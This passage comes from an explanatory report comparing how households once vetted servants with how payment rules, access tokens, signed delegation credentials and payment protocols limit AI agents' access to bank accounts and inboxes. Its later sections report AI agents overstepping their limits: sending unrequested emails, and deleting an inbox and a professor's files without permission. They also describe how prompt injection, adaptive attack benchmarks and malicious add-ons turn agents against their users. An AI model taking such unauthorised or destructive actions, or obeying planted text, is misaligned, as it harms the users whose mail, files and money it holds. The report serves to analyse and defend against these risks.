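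This is good evidence that stricter training requirements don't make customers noticeably happier, but much weaker evidence about safety. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss dangers that customers can't see and rare but serious mistakes. A customer might give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire six years later. Their score also measured training, fees and age limits, not whether the state excluded people with criminal records. A state could drop a pointless exam and still refuse to license a locksmith with a recent burglary conviction.

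### A licence as proof of a clean record

Blair and Chung collected 16,343 legal restrictions on licences for people with felony convictions and combined them with a national survey of workers' pay. Ohio had 83 such bans, 59 of them permanent, while Wyoming had 23. Most of the ten most restricted occupations involved helping customers directly.

Their idea was that an employer who can't see an applicant's criminal record may guess from the applicant's race. If the applicant has a licence that people with felony convictions can't get, the employer knows the applicant has no such conviction and doesn't have to guess. If so, the licence should be worth most to Black men, because employers are most likely to wrongly suspect them of having a record.

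The wage data fit this explanation. Black men with any licence earned 12.5% more per hour than similar Black men without one, compared with a 7.5% difference for white men. The pay gap between Black and white men was 43% smaller among licensed workers. The published version, Blair and Chung (2025), reports that Black men gained most from licences that restrict people with felony convictions, particularly at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on job applications.

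Blair and Chung compared states at one point in time, without an experiment, so other differences between licensed and unlicensed workers might explain part of the result. It did hold in several tests for such differences. The wages show that employers value a licence as a sign of a clean record, but they aren't evidence that licence holders steal less.

A licence works as a signal because some people can't get one. Blair and Chung (2020) point out in a theoretical paper, *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination*, that a licence which costs nothing to obtain screens nobody out. An honest Black applicant may benefit from a ban on licensing people with felony convictions, but someone who committed a felony at 19 and has behaved well for 20 years may lose the chance to do the job at all. Such bans could also cause some crime. Mitchell and Palagashvili (2022) argue that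 licensing barriers contribute to reoffending, and Blumstein and Nakamura cite research in which stable employment strongly predicted that people would give up crime.

A time-limited ban would keep much of the benefit while excluding fewer people. A state could bar only those with recent convictions for relevant crimes, which is roughly what the evidence on old arrests would support.

### Online reviews

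Customers in the home-services study responded far more to reviews than to licences. On average, 7% of offers led to a recorded hire. After a professional's first review appeared, their chance of being hired rose by 2.8 percentage points. In a smaller sample, where Farronato and colleagues could time the customer's decision more precisely, the rise was 10 points.

A review is a kind of reference, but it avoids some of the weaknesses of the character references that servants once needed. A worker doesn't need a former employer's help to get one, and a single vindictive customer can't easily ruin someone who has 50 other reviews. Reviews also give the worker a reason to behave, since a bad one may lose them future jobs. For this reason, some economists think a good review system could replace much of licensing. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers already treat licences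 and reviews as substitutes.

*Beyond the Stars* (2026) lists several problems that researchers have identified with online reviews, including fake reviews, inflated scores and the difficulty of judging newcomers. In the home-services data, the median offer came from someone with an average of 4.9 stars out of 5, so scores give customers little help in telling excellent workers from merely decent ones.

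The most serious problem for householders is that reviews, like references, cover only what customers notice. Customers notice a dirty oven, but they may never find out that the cleaner copied the key.

Even if customers noticed every theft, a good history would offer only limited reassurance about rare misconduct. A cleaner who steals on one visit in 50 has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of getting through 40 visits without a theft, so 40 perfect reviews could easily belong to a thief. The same reviews would be excellent evidence of punctuality, because someone who is late half the time would almost never get through 40 visits without a complaint.

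### What the past can show about future conduct

A criminal record is most useful when it contains something recent and relevant. A conviction last year for stealing from an elderly client is a strong reason not to give someone a key to another client's home. An arrest 20 years ago for a fight is very little help in predicting whether they would steal.

A clean record is less informative than a bad one, because both honest people and undetected thieves can have one. How much it means depends on how likely earlier misconduct was to be discovered. Ten clean years in a shop that counts its tills every night are better evidence of honesty than ten clean years in homes where nobody counted anything. A register of AI agents would have a similar weakness if it listed only failures that someone had noticed and reported.

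No check can rule out a later change in circumstances, such as a carer getting access for the first time to an account with $300,000 in it. Repeating the check every year would pick up new convictions, but only after someone had caught the carer stealing. A client who wants to prevent the first theft has to limit what the carer can access.

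## Software with access to bank accounts and inboxes

A bank can limit an outside program to certain information and cancel its access at any time. The first budgeting services had no such limits. By the time people began to connect AI agents to their accounts, the European Union already licensed firms whose software read bank accounts or started payments, and required them to carry insurance.

### Passwords as copied keys

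Budgeting services such as Mint, which opened in the United States in 2007, showed customers all their accounts and spending in one place. Most banks offered no way for an outside program to fetch this information, so the services asked customers for their bank usernames and passwords. The services' software then logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the bank's web pages, a method called **screen scraping**.

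Suppose a customer gives a budgeting service her bank password so that it can add up her grocery spending. The service needs only one list of transactions, but anyone with the password can also read her mortgage statements and, unless the bank asks for a second check, send money. The password works until she changes it, even if she stopped using the service years ago, and changing it also shuts out every other program she gave it to. The bank's log records every visit as hers, so if money disappears, it is hard to tell whether it was sent by her, the service, or a thief who broke into the service's computers.

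Screen scraping has lasted a long time despite these problems. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* reports that in 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was still asking about the risks of screen scraping and the alternatives to it.

### How an access token works

The main alternative is an **access token**, a long string of characters that a bank or email company issues to one program for one customer. Most large companies do this using OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012.

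Suppose the same customer connects a budgeting app to her bank with a token. The app sends her to the bank's own website, where she logs in, so the app never receives her password. The bank shows her a **consent screen**, which names the app and lists the access it is requesting, such as her balances and the past year's transactions. If she agrees, the bank sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for a token.

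The app attaches the token to every request. The bank checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that it permits the request. If the token permits only reading account data and the app tries to send €50, the bank refuses. Because the bank enforces this limit, it holds even if the app is faulty or malicious. Each app has its own token, so the bank can record which app made which request.

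Access tokens expire, often after about an hour, but companies commonly also issue a longer-lasting **refresh token**, which the app can use to get new access tokens without asking the customer again. A forgotten app can therefore keep its access for years unless the bank sets an end date. European rules limit this for apps that read bank accounts by normally requiring the customer to confirm her identity with the bank again every 180 days.

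She can also revoke the app's access in her bank's settings, and her other apps will keep working. This is much better than changing a password, although revoking access can't retrieve information the app has already copied.

Tokens also have weaknesses. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires or the customer revokes it. The bank checks only whether a request is within the token's scope, so an app allowed to start payments could still pay the wrong electricity company. The customer also still needs a password to log in and give consent. Shah (2026) complains in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking* that this excludes people who don't bank online.

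### Security reviews for apps that read email

A consent screen shows a user what an app will be able to read, but not whether its developer will keep the information safe. Google therefore requires some developers to pass a review before the public can connect their apps to Gmail.

Google puts permission to read an inbox in its strictest category, "restricted", and permission only to send mail one level lower, in "sensitive". A thief would usually gain more from reading an inbox than from sending mail, because an inbox can hold years of private email and the links people use to reset their other passwords, though the ranking may surprise someone who worries about an assistant sending embarrassing messages.

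To get restricted access, a developer must show Google that the app needs it and accept limits on how the data is used, such as a ban on using people's messages to target advertisements. If the app stores the data on a server or passes it through one, an outside assessor must also review the app's security at least every 12 months.

The security assessment works better than a one-off background check because it happens before the app gets access and the developer has to repeat it. But the developer pays for the assessment, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient. The assessment also covers only security, not judgement, so an email assistant could protect its data perfectly and still send a confidential letter to the wrong person.

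Apps for personal use are exempt, so someone who sets up an AI agent for their own mailbox may never encounter the review.

### European licences for outside access to bank accounts

Google requires its review as a condition of using its product, while the European Union requires vetting by law for firms that want access to their customers' accounts at banks. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (**PSD2**) has applied since January 2018 and covers two kinds of firm that previously operated without a licence in most EU countries. **Account information services** read a customer's accounts, often at several banks, as a budgeting app does. **Payment initiation services** start a payment from the customer's bank account, for example when she buys shoes online without a card. Firms that only read accounts must register with a national supervisor, while firms that start payments need full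 authorisation.

These firms don't hold their customers' money, so lawmakers thought it excessive to hold them to the same ongoing capital requirements as other payment companies. But a firm with few assets might then be unable to pay for harm it caused, like Shavell's judgment-proof defendant. PSD2 therefore requires both kinds of firm to have professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims against a business for its mistakes, or a comparable guarantee.

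The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, surveyed the market before writing its rules on such cover. The EBA's *Guidelines on the criteria on how to stipulate the minimum monetary amount* (2017) reports that none of the 26 countries surveyed required it, and that only a small number of firms had it.

If a payment firm sends a customer's money without her permission, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, without waiting for anyone to settle who was at fault. That is much better for her than a cleaning bond that pays only after a conviction. If the payment firm was at fault, it must then compensate the bank, and its insurance covers that debt. For firms that read accounts, the insurance must cover their liability to customers and banks when someone accesses or uses account information without permission.

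In the guidelines, the EBA also put compensation ahead of deterrence by telling supervisors to reject any policy with a deductible that could reduce these refunds. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured firm pays itself. It would give the firm a reason to be careful, but if the firm had no money, the customer or the bank might have to absorb that part.

### How much insurance a firm needs

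The guidelines calculate the minimum cover by adding three amounts:

minimum cover = risk profile + type of activity + size of activity.

For a firm that starts payments, the **risk profile** is the value of refund requests over the past 12 months, plus an amount based on the number of payments. The **type of activity** adds nothing if the firm offers only this service, and €50,000 if it also has a business outside payments. The €50,000 does not apply if the firm insures the other business separately, or if its supervisor has required it to put the payment service in a separate company. The **size of activity** depends on the total value of the payments.

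Suppose a firm that does nothing else started 200,000 payments in the past year, worth €12 million in total, and received refund requests for €30,000:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: refund requests | All €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Risk: number of payments | 40% of the first 10,000, 25% of the next 90,000 and 10% of the other 100,000 | €36,500 |
| Type of activity | Payment initiation only | €0 |
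| Size: value of payments | 40% of the first €500,000, 25% of the next €500,000, 10% of the next €4 million, 5% of the next €5 million and 0.025% of the last €2 million | €975,500 |
| **Minimum cover** | | **€1,042,000** |

The formula counts each payment as one euro, which is crude but easy to check. In this example, the minimum cover is nearly 9% of all the money the firm moved, which looks generous.

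Larger firms need far less cover in proportion to their payments. The EBA's draft set the rate for the highest band of payments at 2.5%, but the EBA cut it to 0.025% after some firms complained that they would need enormous policies. If a firm starts payments worth €1 billion a year, the part of its cover based on size is about €1.2 million, compared with about €25.7 million at the draft rate. The lower rate would be reasonable if every loss were small and separate, such as one customer's misdirected payment, but the same software handles all of the firm's payments, so one fault could affect thousands of customers on the same day. If it misdirected 1% of a year's payments, the loss would be €10 million.

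The minimum insurance can also be very low for firms that read accounts, because it depends on the number of customers and accounts, not on how much money the accounts hold or how private the information is. For a firm with 50,000 customers, two accounts per customer and no refund requests, the accounts add €26,500 and the customers €6,515, which comes to €33,015, or about 66 cents per customer. The firm could buy more insurance, and it would still owe whatever a court ordered it to pay after a data breach. But if it had only the minimum insurance and no other money, its customers would get almost nothing.

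New firms have no past year to measure, so the guidelines use their forecasts, with a minimum of €50,000 for each of the three figures. In EBA's *Minimum monetary amount of professional indemnity insurance in ongoing supervision* (2025), Estonia's financial supervisor asked what happens to these minimums later. It described a firm that needed €150,000 of cover when it applied for authorisation. In its first year, the firm started 15 payments, worth €100 in total, and received no refund requests. Under the formula, its required cover fell to 40% of 15 plus 40% of 100, or €46. The EBA replied that the €50,000 minimums do not apply to a firm that has offered services in the past 12 months.

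€46 is too little, because an error in a single payment could cost one customer thousands of euros, even though the firm had moved only €100. The formula is based on how much the firm has used its access, but the possible loss depends on how much money the firm can reach. The English Court of Protection has a better approach. When it sets the bond for someone managing a vulnerable person's money, it considers how much the manager could take.

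The EBA had little data on refund requests and insurance costs when it designed the formula, so it adapted an existing one for payment companies' capital. The founders of the Guarantee Society, by contrast, collected figures on theft before they sold their first bond. The EBA said it would review the guidelines regularly. The best test of the formula would be figures on claims since 2018 and on how often the cover was too small.

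Some firms have also had trouble buying insurance. When the EBA consulted on its draft, several respondents said that hardly any insurers offered this kind of policy in some countries. Vixio's *EBA Clarifies PSD2 Rules On Safeguarding, Fraud And Transparency* reports that firms may instead set aside enough of their own money, provided it would remain available to claimants if the firm became insolvent. This lets a good firm operate even if no insurer will cover it, but it also removes an insurer that might have checked the firm's security or charged more for a bad risk.

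### Refused and withdrawn applications

Supervisors turn some applicants away. The EBA's *Peer review follow-up report on authorisation under PSD2* (2025) covers applications from 2022 to 2024 by all kinds of payment and electronic-money institutions, not only those that read accounts or start payments. Lithuania received the most applications, 80. It approved 11% and rejected 34%, and applicants withdrew 54%.

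Rejection counts alone are misleading. Ten national authorities reported no rejections, partly because supervisors often encourage weak applicants to withdraw, and some screen out unsuitable firms before they formally apply. Approval rates ranged from zero in a few countries with hardly any applications to 69% in Latvia. The typical country took about nine and a half months to reach a decision, mostly because applications were incomplete or poor.

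It is hard to say how many of the unsuccessful applicants would have harmed anyone. Some may have been dishonest, but others probably just underestimated the paperwork. The EBA also found that countries still differ in what they expect of applicants, which may encourage firms to apply wherever it is easiest. This affects customers elsewhere because a firm authorised in one EU country can offer its services in the others.

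### What is changing in Europe and the United States

The EU is about to replace PSD2 with two laws. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) explains that a new directive, PSD3, will mainly govern the authorisation and supervision of payment firms, while a regulation will cover customers' rights and outside access to accounts. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, which should reduce differences between countries.

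On 29 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its first-reading position on both laws by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The laws also need the European Parliament's approval. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says countries will have 21 months to put the directive into national law once it is in force. PSD2 and its insurance formula are therefore likely to apply until the second half of 2028.

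The United States has no similar federal licence, and no compulsory insurance, for firms that read bank accounts. Companies that take in customers' money and pass it on usually need state licences, which often require a surety bond, but a budgeting app that only reads transactions doesn't handle money.

American law has treated software's access to bank accounts as a question of customers' rights to their own information. CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* explains that Section 1033 of a 2010 consumer-protection law requires banks to give customers their transaction data on request, subject to CFPB rules. The CFPB took until October 2024 to finish those rules. They would have let customers authorize an app to collect the data, but only for a year at a time unless the customer renewed its access.

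Forcht Bank, in Kentucky, sued on 22 October 2024 to stop the CFPB's 2024 rule on personal financial data. The CFPB's new leadership then decided to rewrite the rule. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) reopened the questions of who may request data on a customer's behalf and whether banks may charge for it, along with security and privacy. In October 2025 the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had finished reconsidering it.

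The CFPB had hoped to have a new rule by the end of 2025. Instead, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026), it dropped a plan for a quick interim rule in favour of the full process, which lets the public comment first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that a proposal went to the White House for review in August 2026, but its text had not been made public.

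The main dispute is over what banks may charge apps for access to customer data. Under one idea being considered, described in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, banks could charge an app once it has made a certain number of free requests. Banks pay to build and protect the systems that apps use, so some charge may be fair. But a high fee could drive apps back to asking customers for their passwords, because a bank can't easily bill a program that it mistakes for a customer. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the app companies to sue, depending on the fees. Until there is an enforceable rule, American banks have a good deal of freedom to decide which outside programs, including AI agents, to let in.

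## AI agents in personal accounts and devices

A budgeting app needs to read a bank account, but an AI agent that does general household work may need access to the user's inbox, calendar and payment card, and to the computer that stores their other passwords.

### What users hand over

The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It began to spread in January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, objected that the name was too close to its own, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and then, a few days later, to OpenClaw. At the end of January, Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported that the code had over 114,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, where Steinberger shares it.

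OpenClaw is software that runs on the user's own computer and lets an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT run commands, change files and send messages there. The user texts it a goal through an app such as WhatsApp, and it works out the steps and installs any software it needs. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* includes an example from the journalist's own use. He forwarded some voice memos to his agent to get transcripts, and the agent downloaded and installed a transcription program and saved the transcripts to his desktop.

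*OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream*, a blog post by the software vendor Composio, quotes a user named Brandon whose agent could log in to his bank and read his text messages, including login codes. Companies text these codes because a thief who steals a password is unlikely to have the phone too, but an agent with access to both the password and the texts can pass the check by itself.

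Brandon had considered this and accepted it. He wrote that a human assistant could steal his credit card, have her computer stolen or be fooled by someone impersonating him. With software he faced other risks, including planted instructions, the model's errors and his own mistakes in setting up the security. His comparison of the kinds of risk is fair, but it doesn't show which risks are greater.

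Other users give their agents less access to start with. A friend of the Scientific American journalist planned to give his agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit, which would cap the loss on that card. Scientific American advises people to treat the agent like a new hire, with minimum permissions, clear rules and close supervision at first.

According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message, and the agent takes part only in group chats that the owner has approved. But the default settings also let an agent that can send messages send them across different conversations and apps, so something it reads in a private WhatsApp chat could end up in a Telegram group.

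Agents from the large AI companies can have similar access. For example, users can link a Gmail account to ChatGPT or let Claude change files on their computers.

### Credentials that link a user to an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn against relying on instructions, the simplest way to limit an agent. In their example, a user wants an agent to buy a flight. The user could type card details into the chat and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but then the money is safe only if the model obeys. It is safer to store the card with a booking service that enforces a spending limit.

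An ordinary access token already lets a service refuse requests outside a fixed scope. South and colleagues want the service to know more, including that the visitor is an AI agent and whom it represents. They propose three linked credentials:

- A **user ID token** identifies the user. Everyday logins through companies such as Google already rely on one.
- An **agent ID token** identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
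- A **delegation token** connects the two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it digitally.

Suppose Maria wants her agent to book a flight for at most $400 by Friday. She logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token that names the airline, the price limit and the deadline. The token contains digital fingerprints of her ID token and the agent's, so it doesn't work for any other user or agent. The airline checks the signature, both identities and whether Maria has revoked the token, and refuses to sell the agent a ticket for more than $400.

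This could prevent some of the disputes that courts now settle through apparent authority. A grocer who gets an unusually large order from a housekeeper has to judge from past orders whether she may place it, while an airline could look up Maria's limit.

The list of limitations could also be useful. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical website and reads a patient's file, which includes a video. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use everything in the file. If the website had received the list, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

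The hard part is writing down what the agent may do. South and colleagues recommend strict limits on resources, such as folders and accounts, with plain-language instructions about tasks, such as "draft a financial report", only as a supplement. This is because ordinary software can reliably check whether a folder is on a list, but not whether an action is part of drafting a report.

Few users would write such a list by hand, but an AI model could draft one for the user to check, based on a request such as "let the agent use the project folders but not the financial ones". South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss errors in a long list and that an attacker might manipulate the model that writes it. The list goes out of date when the user adds folders. The identity provider may also be able to see every service the agent visits, which would give one company a detailed picture of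 the user's life.

### One payment from invoice to bank

Several companies have designed similar credentials for payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's permission is a signed **mandate**. Software ties the mandate to the purchase with a **hash**, a short code computed from the purchase details, which changes if any of them change. A mandate for $90 shoes from one shop therefore can't be used for $900 shoes or at a different shop.

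Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate a shopping agent at its online checkout. Many websites try to block automated visitors, so a merchant that wants to sell to these agents needs a way to recognise them. Recognising the agent doesn't tell the merchant what the user agreed to buy, so the protocol could work together with a scheme that does.

A more elaborate proposal comes from Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper by executives of the company ChainIT. It is about business payments, but the steps would be much the same for a household. In their example, a finance director named Jane lets an agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A $3,800 invoice arrives from one of these vendors:

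1. The agent writes out the full payment, including the payee, the destination account and the amount, and the system computes a hash from it.
2. Conventional software, which an attacker can't persuade as they might an AI model, checks the agent's identity, Jane's current authority, the vendor and the limits.
3. The system reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within minutes.
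5. The program that connects to the bank computes the hash again from the actual payment instruction. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the money.
6. The system records each step and the outcome.

The agent never gets unrestricted access to the company's bank account. The system reserves money for each payment so that simultaneous payments can't exceed the agent's allowance. If $5,000 of the allowance remains and the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at once, both could pass a simple balance check. With a reservation, the system reserves $4,000 for the first payment and refuses the second.

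For a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane and a second person must both approve the same hash of the payment details. If a fraudster changes the destination account after Jane approves, the hash changes and her approval no longer counts.

Blackburn and colleagues are describing their own company's design, and their scenario is hypothetical. But the reasoning behind the limits is sound. An agent that went completely wrong could misspend at most $25,000 in a month, and only with vendors the company already uses, which might well refund the money.

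None of these checks can establish that the payment was a good idea. Suppose the $3,800 invoice is for servers that nobody ordered. The vendor is on the list, the amount is within the limit and every signature is valid, so the payment goes through. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice, or prevent misuse by an attacker who has taken over the agent while it can still use its key.

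Household purchases have the same problem. If someone asks for walking boots under £100 and the agent buys a non-refundable pair in the wrong size, the mandate is still genuine and the hash still matches. The signature can prove that the user's key approved the purchase, but not that the user wanted those boots. The Act of 1792 had a similar limit, since it punished people who forged references but did little about genuine references that were wrong.

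### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent may exceed its instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In September 2026, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). The claim is unverified, and even if true, one case would be little evidence of how often this happens.

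Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested agents in a simulated world of shops, landlords, clinics and friends, each with an inbox. They wrote 60 tasks with a trap and ran each three times per system. In some, the user's wording suggested sending a message but didn't authorise it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hadn't approved. In others, the agent could leak private information in a group email. Each trap had a matching task in which acting was correct, so an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything. The researchers used another 104 tasks to measure whether agents could finish ordinary errands.

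| System | Trap runs with a violation | Errand runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 72 of 175 (41%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 of 169 (28%) | 51% |
| OpenClaw | 46 of 174 (26%) | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 of 174 (25%) | 64% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 20 of 173 (12%) | 70% |
| Fo | 10 of 172 (6%) | 71% |

Some violations were debatable, and a few were grading errors. After reading them all, Olieslagers and colleagues counted clear harm in 34 runs for GLM, 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude and none for Fo. Claude, the best of the three basic models, did something clearly harmful in about 9% of the trap runs.

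Wajo makes Fo, and it also ran the test and designed the traps, so Fo's lead deserves some scepticism. OpenClaw also had fewer tools. Even with zero clear harms in 172 runs, the true rate could be nearly 2%, and it could be higher because the runs repeat the same 60 tasks. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary use, where most tasks contain no trap.

How Fo's guardrails work is more informative than its score. The improvement came from a limit outside the model, much as a bank's refusal protects a customer from a faulty app. With the guardrails on, the model still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about, but a separate check held each message until the user approved or rejected it.

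The guardrails had drawbacks. Fo asked the simulated user for a reply about 0.8 times per trap run, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the basic models. It was also slightly less likely to go ahead when it should have, and it sometimes removed details the user wanted to share, such as travel dates.

### Deleted mail and files

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

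Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it caused no problems, but her real inbox was much larger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software **compacts** it by replacing earlier text with something shorter. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said her instruction got lost during compaction. The database records that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while a speaker at a technology conference said it deleted the whole inbox.

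Her trial run resembled a new employee's probation period, but it failed because the test was easier than the job. The fault appears only in long sessions, so a small inbox could not reveal it. A token that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented deletions in both inboxes, because the mail company enforces that limit and compaction can't erase it.

In another case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude later recovered the files through the online storage service Dropbox.

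A backup is an unusually good safeguard against this kind of error because it restores exactly what the user lost. A cleaner's employer has no equivalent for a broken heirloom. But a backup can't reverse a payment or make a leaked email private again.

These stories can't show how common such errors are, because people post about an agent that deletes their inbox but seldom about one that sorts it correctly. The people who tell them also know a lot about technology or write for a living, so their stories are more likely to reach a newspaper.

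### Prompt injection

**Prompt injection** is text planted in an email, page or file that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction. The agent's model receives the user's request and the email's contents together as text, and has to work out which words to obey. An attacker can therefore exploit the agent's existing access without stealing a password, by getting the right words in front of it.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of what users say about OpenClaw, quotes one who had run the program for a few months and was growing more worried about prompt injection. The study classes this as a harm that users anticipate rather than one they have experienced.

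*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight web-browsing agents on nine simulated websites for activities such as travel and shopping. While each agent worked on an ordinary task, an attacking program tried to make it do something else, such as change an account setting. The attacking program learned from its earlier attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the unauthorised change was still there when the agent finished.

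On average, 20.4% of the attacks worked, compared with 15.2% when the attacking program could not adapt. The attacks also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 61.9% to 44.4%.

The 20.4% average combines attacks that planted content in web pages, including pop-ups and advertisements, with attacks that added text to the user's own instruction. Adding to the instruction is harder because the attacker first needs access to it, but users can add the attacker's text themselves by pasting in a prompt copied from a stranger's website.

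*INFUSE* (2026), a test with 40 tasks, found a similar average. An AI judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a stricter automatic check found 15.4%. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may be safer partly because it is worse at carrying out anyone's instructions, including an attacker's.

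All these rates depend on the attacker, and an agent that resists one may still fall for another. The security company Gray Swan has trained an AI attacker and used it on 85 recorded tasks by coding and personal agents, some of them in OpenClaw. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the test, urges caution in comparing models because the attacker trained against Claude models.

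A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying, and sending 50 emails costs almost nothing. If each email has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Attackers can also reach an agent through software its owner installs. OpenClaw users share add-ons called skills, which connect the agent to other programs. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly that showed how easily someone could spread a harmful skill through the public collection of skills. O'Reilly also found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet. An intruder who controlled one could change messages or hide them from its owner, so the owner might not notice that anything was wrong.

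### The servant deceived at the door

An agent that falls for prompt injection is a little like a loyal footman who lets in a burglar dressed as a tradesman. A truthful reference would have praised the footman's honesty, and a bond against his dishonesty wouldn't cover the stolen silver. Most of the older safeguards were designed to deal with servants who steal, so they offer limited help when someone fools an honest one.

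The deception works differently on an AI agent than on the footman. The footman knows his employer's face and voice, and he would find it odd if a stranger's letter told him to hand over the silver. An AI agent has far weaker ways to tell its user from a stranger, because the words of both reach the model as text. Some models are better at telling them apart, but *INFUSE* shows that even newer ones still make mistakes.

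Attacks on agents can also reach far more people. A burglar in disguise has to visit one house at a time, and a neighbour may recognise him. An attacker can send the same message to the agents of a million people, many of which run on the same model. If it works on only 1% of them, the attacker has access to 10,000 people's email and money. But a provider that discovers the trick can update the model for all its users at once, whereas footmen had to be warned house by house.

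A householder who worries that a disguised burglar might fool the footman can lock up the silver and not give the footman a key. OpenClaw's developers give broadly similar advice. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*, they do not treat the model as trustworthy in their security policy, and they tell users to assume that planted text can manipulate it. South and colleagues likewise favour limits on resources because these restrict what an agent can do even after someone has tricked it.

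One way to apply this is to let an agent read strangers' messages but not send mail or spend money. But many useful jobs require both. To pay an electricity bill, the agent has to read a message from outside and then send money. The user can still restrict payments to a fixed list of companies and set a monthly maximum for each. A planted instruction could then make the agent overpay the electricity company, up to that maximum, but couldn't make it send money to a thief.

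## Testing, certifying and registering AI agents

Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do, but the user still has to choose an agent. Householders who hired servants and cleaners relied on references, trial periods, licences and registry offices. Each of these has a rough counterpart for software:

| Vetting of people | Counterpart for AI agents | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from a former employer | Test report published by the developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
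| Trial period | Staged access, which starts small and grows | The user |
| Licence | Certificate | A private company and its auditors |
| Registry office | Public register of providers | A government agency, under a bill in the US Senate |

A certificate is weaker than a licence, because a company can legally sell an agent without one.

### Developers' test reports

AI companies often publish a **system card** when they release a product. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes system cards as formal safety and evaluation documents that cover, among other things, how independently an agent works and what risks it poses. A system card is a kind of reference, since it lets strangers learn from someone who has seen the agent at work. But the developer who writes it is also selling the agent and earns money from everyone the card persuades,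 whereas a mistress gained little by praising a maid who was leaving.

Many agents have no system card of their own, only one for the underlying model. But Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that the behaviour that matters most for safety also depends on an agent's planning, tools and memory.

The Index covers 30 widely used agents that were available by 31 December 2025. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and 23 had no information about tests by outsiders. The researchers looked for eight types of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight.

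Developers of nine agents published scores for ability, often without any safety results. This is like giving a cook a reference that covers her skill but omits why she lost her last job.

Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and no sign of outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to attack Comet, including one that could make it treat text on a malicious web page as a command.

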